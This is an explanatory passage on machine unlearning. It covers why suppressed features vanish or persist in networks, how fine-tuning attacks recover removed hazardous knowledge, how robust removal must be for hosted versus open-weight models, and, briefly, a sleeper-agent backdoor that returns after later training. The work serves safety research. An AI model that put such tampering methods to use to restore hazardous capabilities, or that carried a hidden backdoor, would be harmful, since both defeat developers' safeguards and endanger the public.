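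Bias restoration stopped working when the first half of the network could change during suppression. B's contribution to the internal state then shrank to about a hundredth of its former size, and a linear probe detected B little better than chance. A more flexible probe still found a trace of B, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.93 before suppression, but adding a little noise to the internal state reduced its score to chance.

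The cause of the shrinking was unexpected. Samanta and colleagues took the networks with the silenced output and trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B at all. B's contribution fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025. When they did the same but kept B out of the inputs, it stayed at 0.2000, and when they trained only B's own output, it fell just to 0.1756. Their explanation is that B disturbs the other outputs without helping to predict them. Under simplifying assumptions, the loss on those outputs is

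L(v) = L(0) + (σ² / n) · vᵀHv

where v is B's contribution to the internal state, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly a contribution in each direction disturbs the other outputs. Training therefore shrinks the parts of v that get in the way. Any part that disturbs nothing adds nothing to the loss, so it stays.

This suggests that a network loses a feature when the feature interferes with useful work, and that penalising the feature's output does comparatively little to remove it. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that this holds for language models, and it may not. In their networks, B was unrelated to everything else, while hazardous biology shares most of its content with ordinary biology, so training on ordinary biology would preserve much of what hazardous biology needs.

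### How much removal is enough

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users can only send it text and can't change its weights. Suppression may be enough there if it holds across the prompts people will send. Tampering is still a useful test for such a model, because a repair that survives fine-tuning will probably also survive prompts that nobody has thought of yet. In the study by Che and colleagues, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models. It also recovered at least as much as a separate attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, in 60 of the models.

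The repair must meet a higher standard if the company trains the model again or lets customers fine-tune it, because it then has to last through training unrelated to the fault. Some repairs don't. In one case, a sleeper agent's backdoor returned once the model stopped talking like a pirate. If the weights were stolen, the company would lose control altogether.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't restrict access to the model or filter its inputs and outputs, and that users can alter its weights and internal states. The removal of hazardous knowledge then has to withstand people who deliberately try to undo it. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* come much closer to that than unlearning that fails within 16 steps of retraining.

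No repair can be expected to withstand unlimited attack. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a large fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining, since anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. A repair for a habit such as cheating needs to withstand much less. Anyone who wants a model that cheats can teach cheating to a model that never did it, so making the repaired model harder to corrupt than that one gains little. People who download a model to use it honestly mainly need the habit not to come back by accident.

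When a company deletes a person's records from a model, or a book whose owner objects, it may have to show that the text is no longer in the model at all, even if the model never repeats it. A probe that detects the text is a reason to doubt the company's claim, but a probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a more flexible probe might still detect the text.
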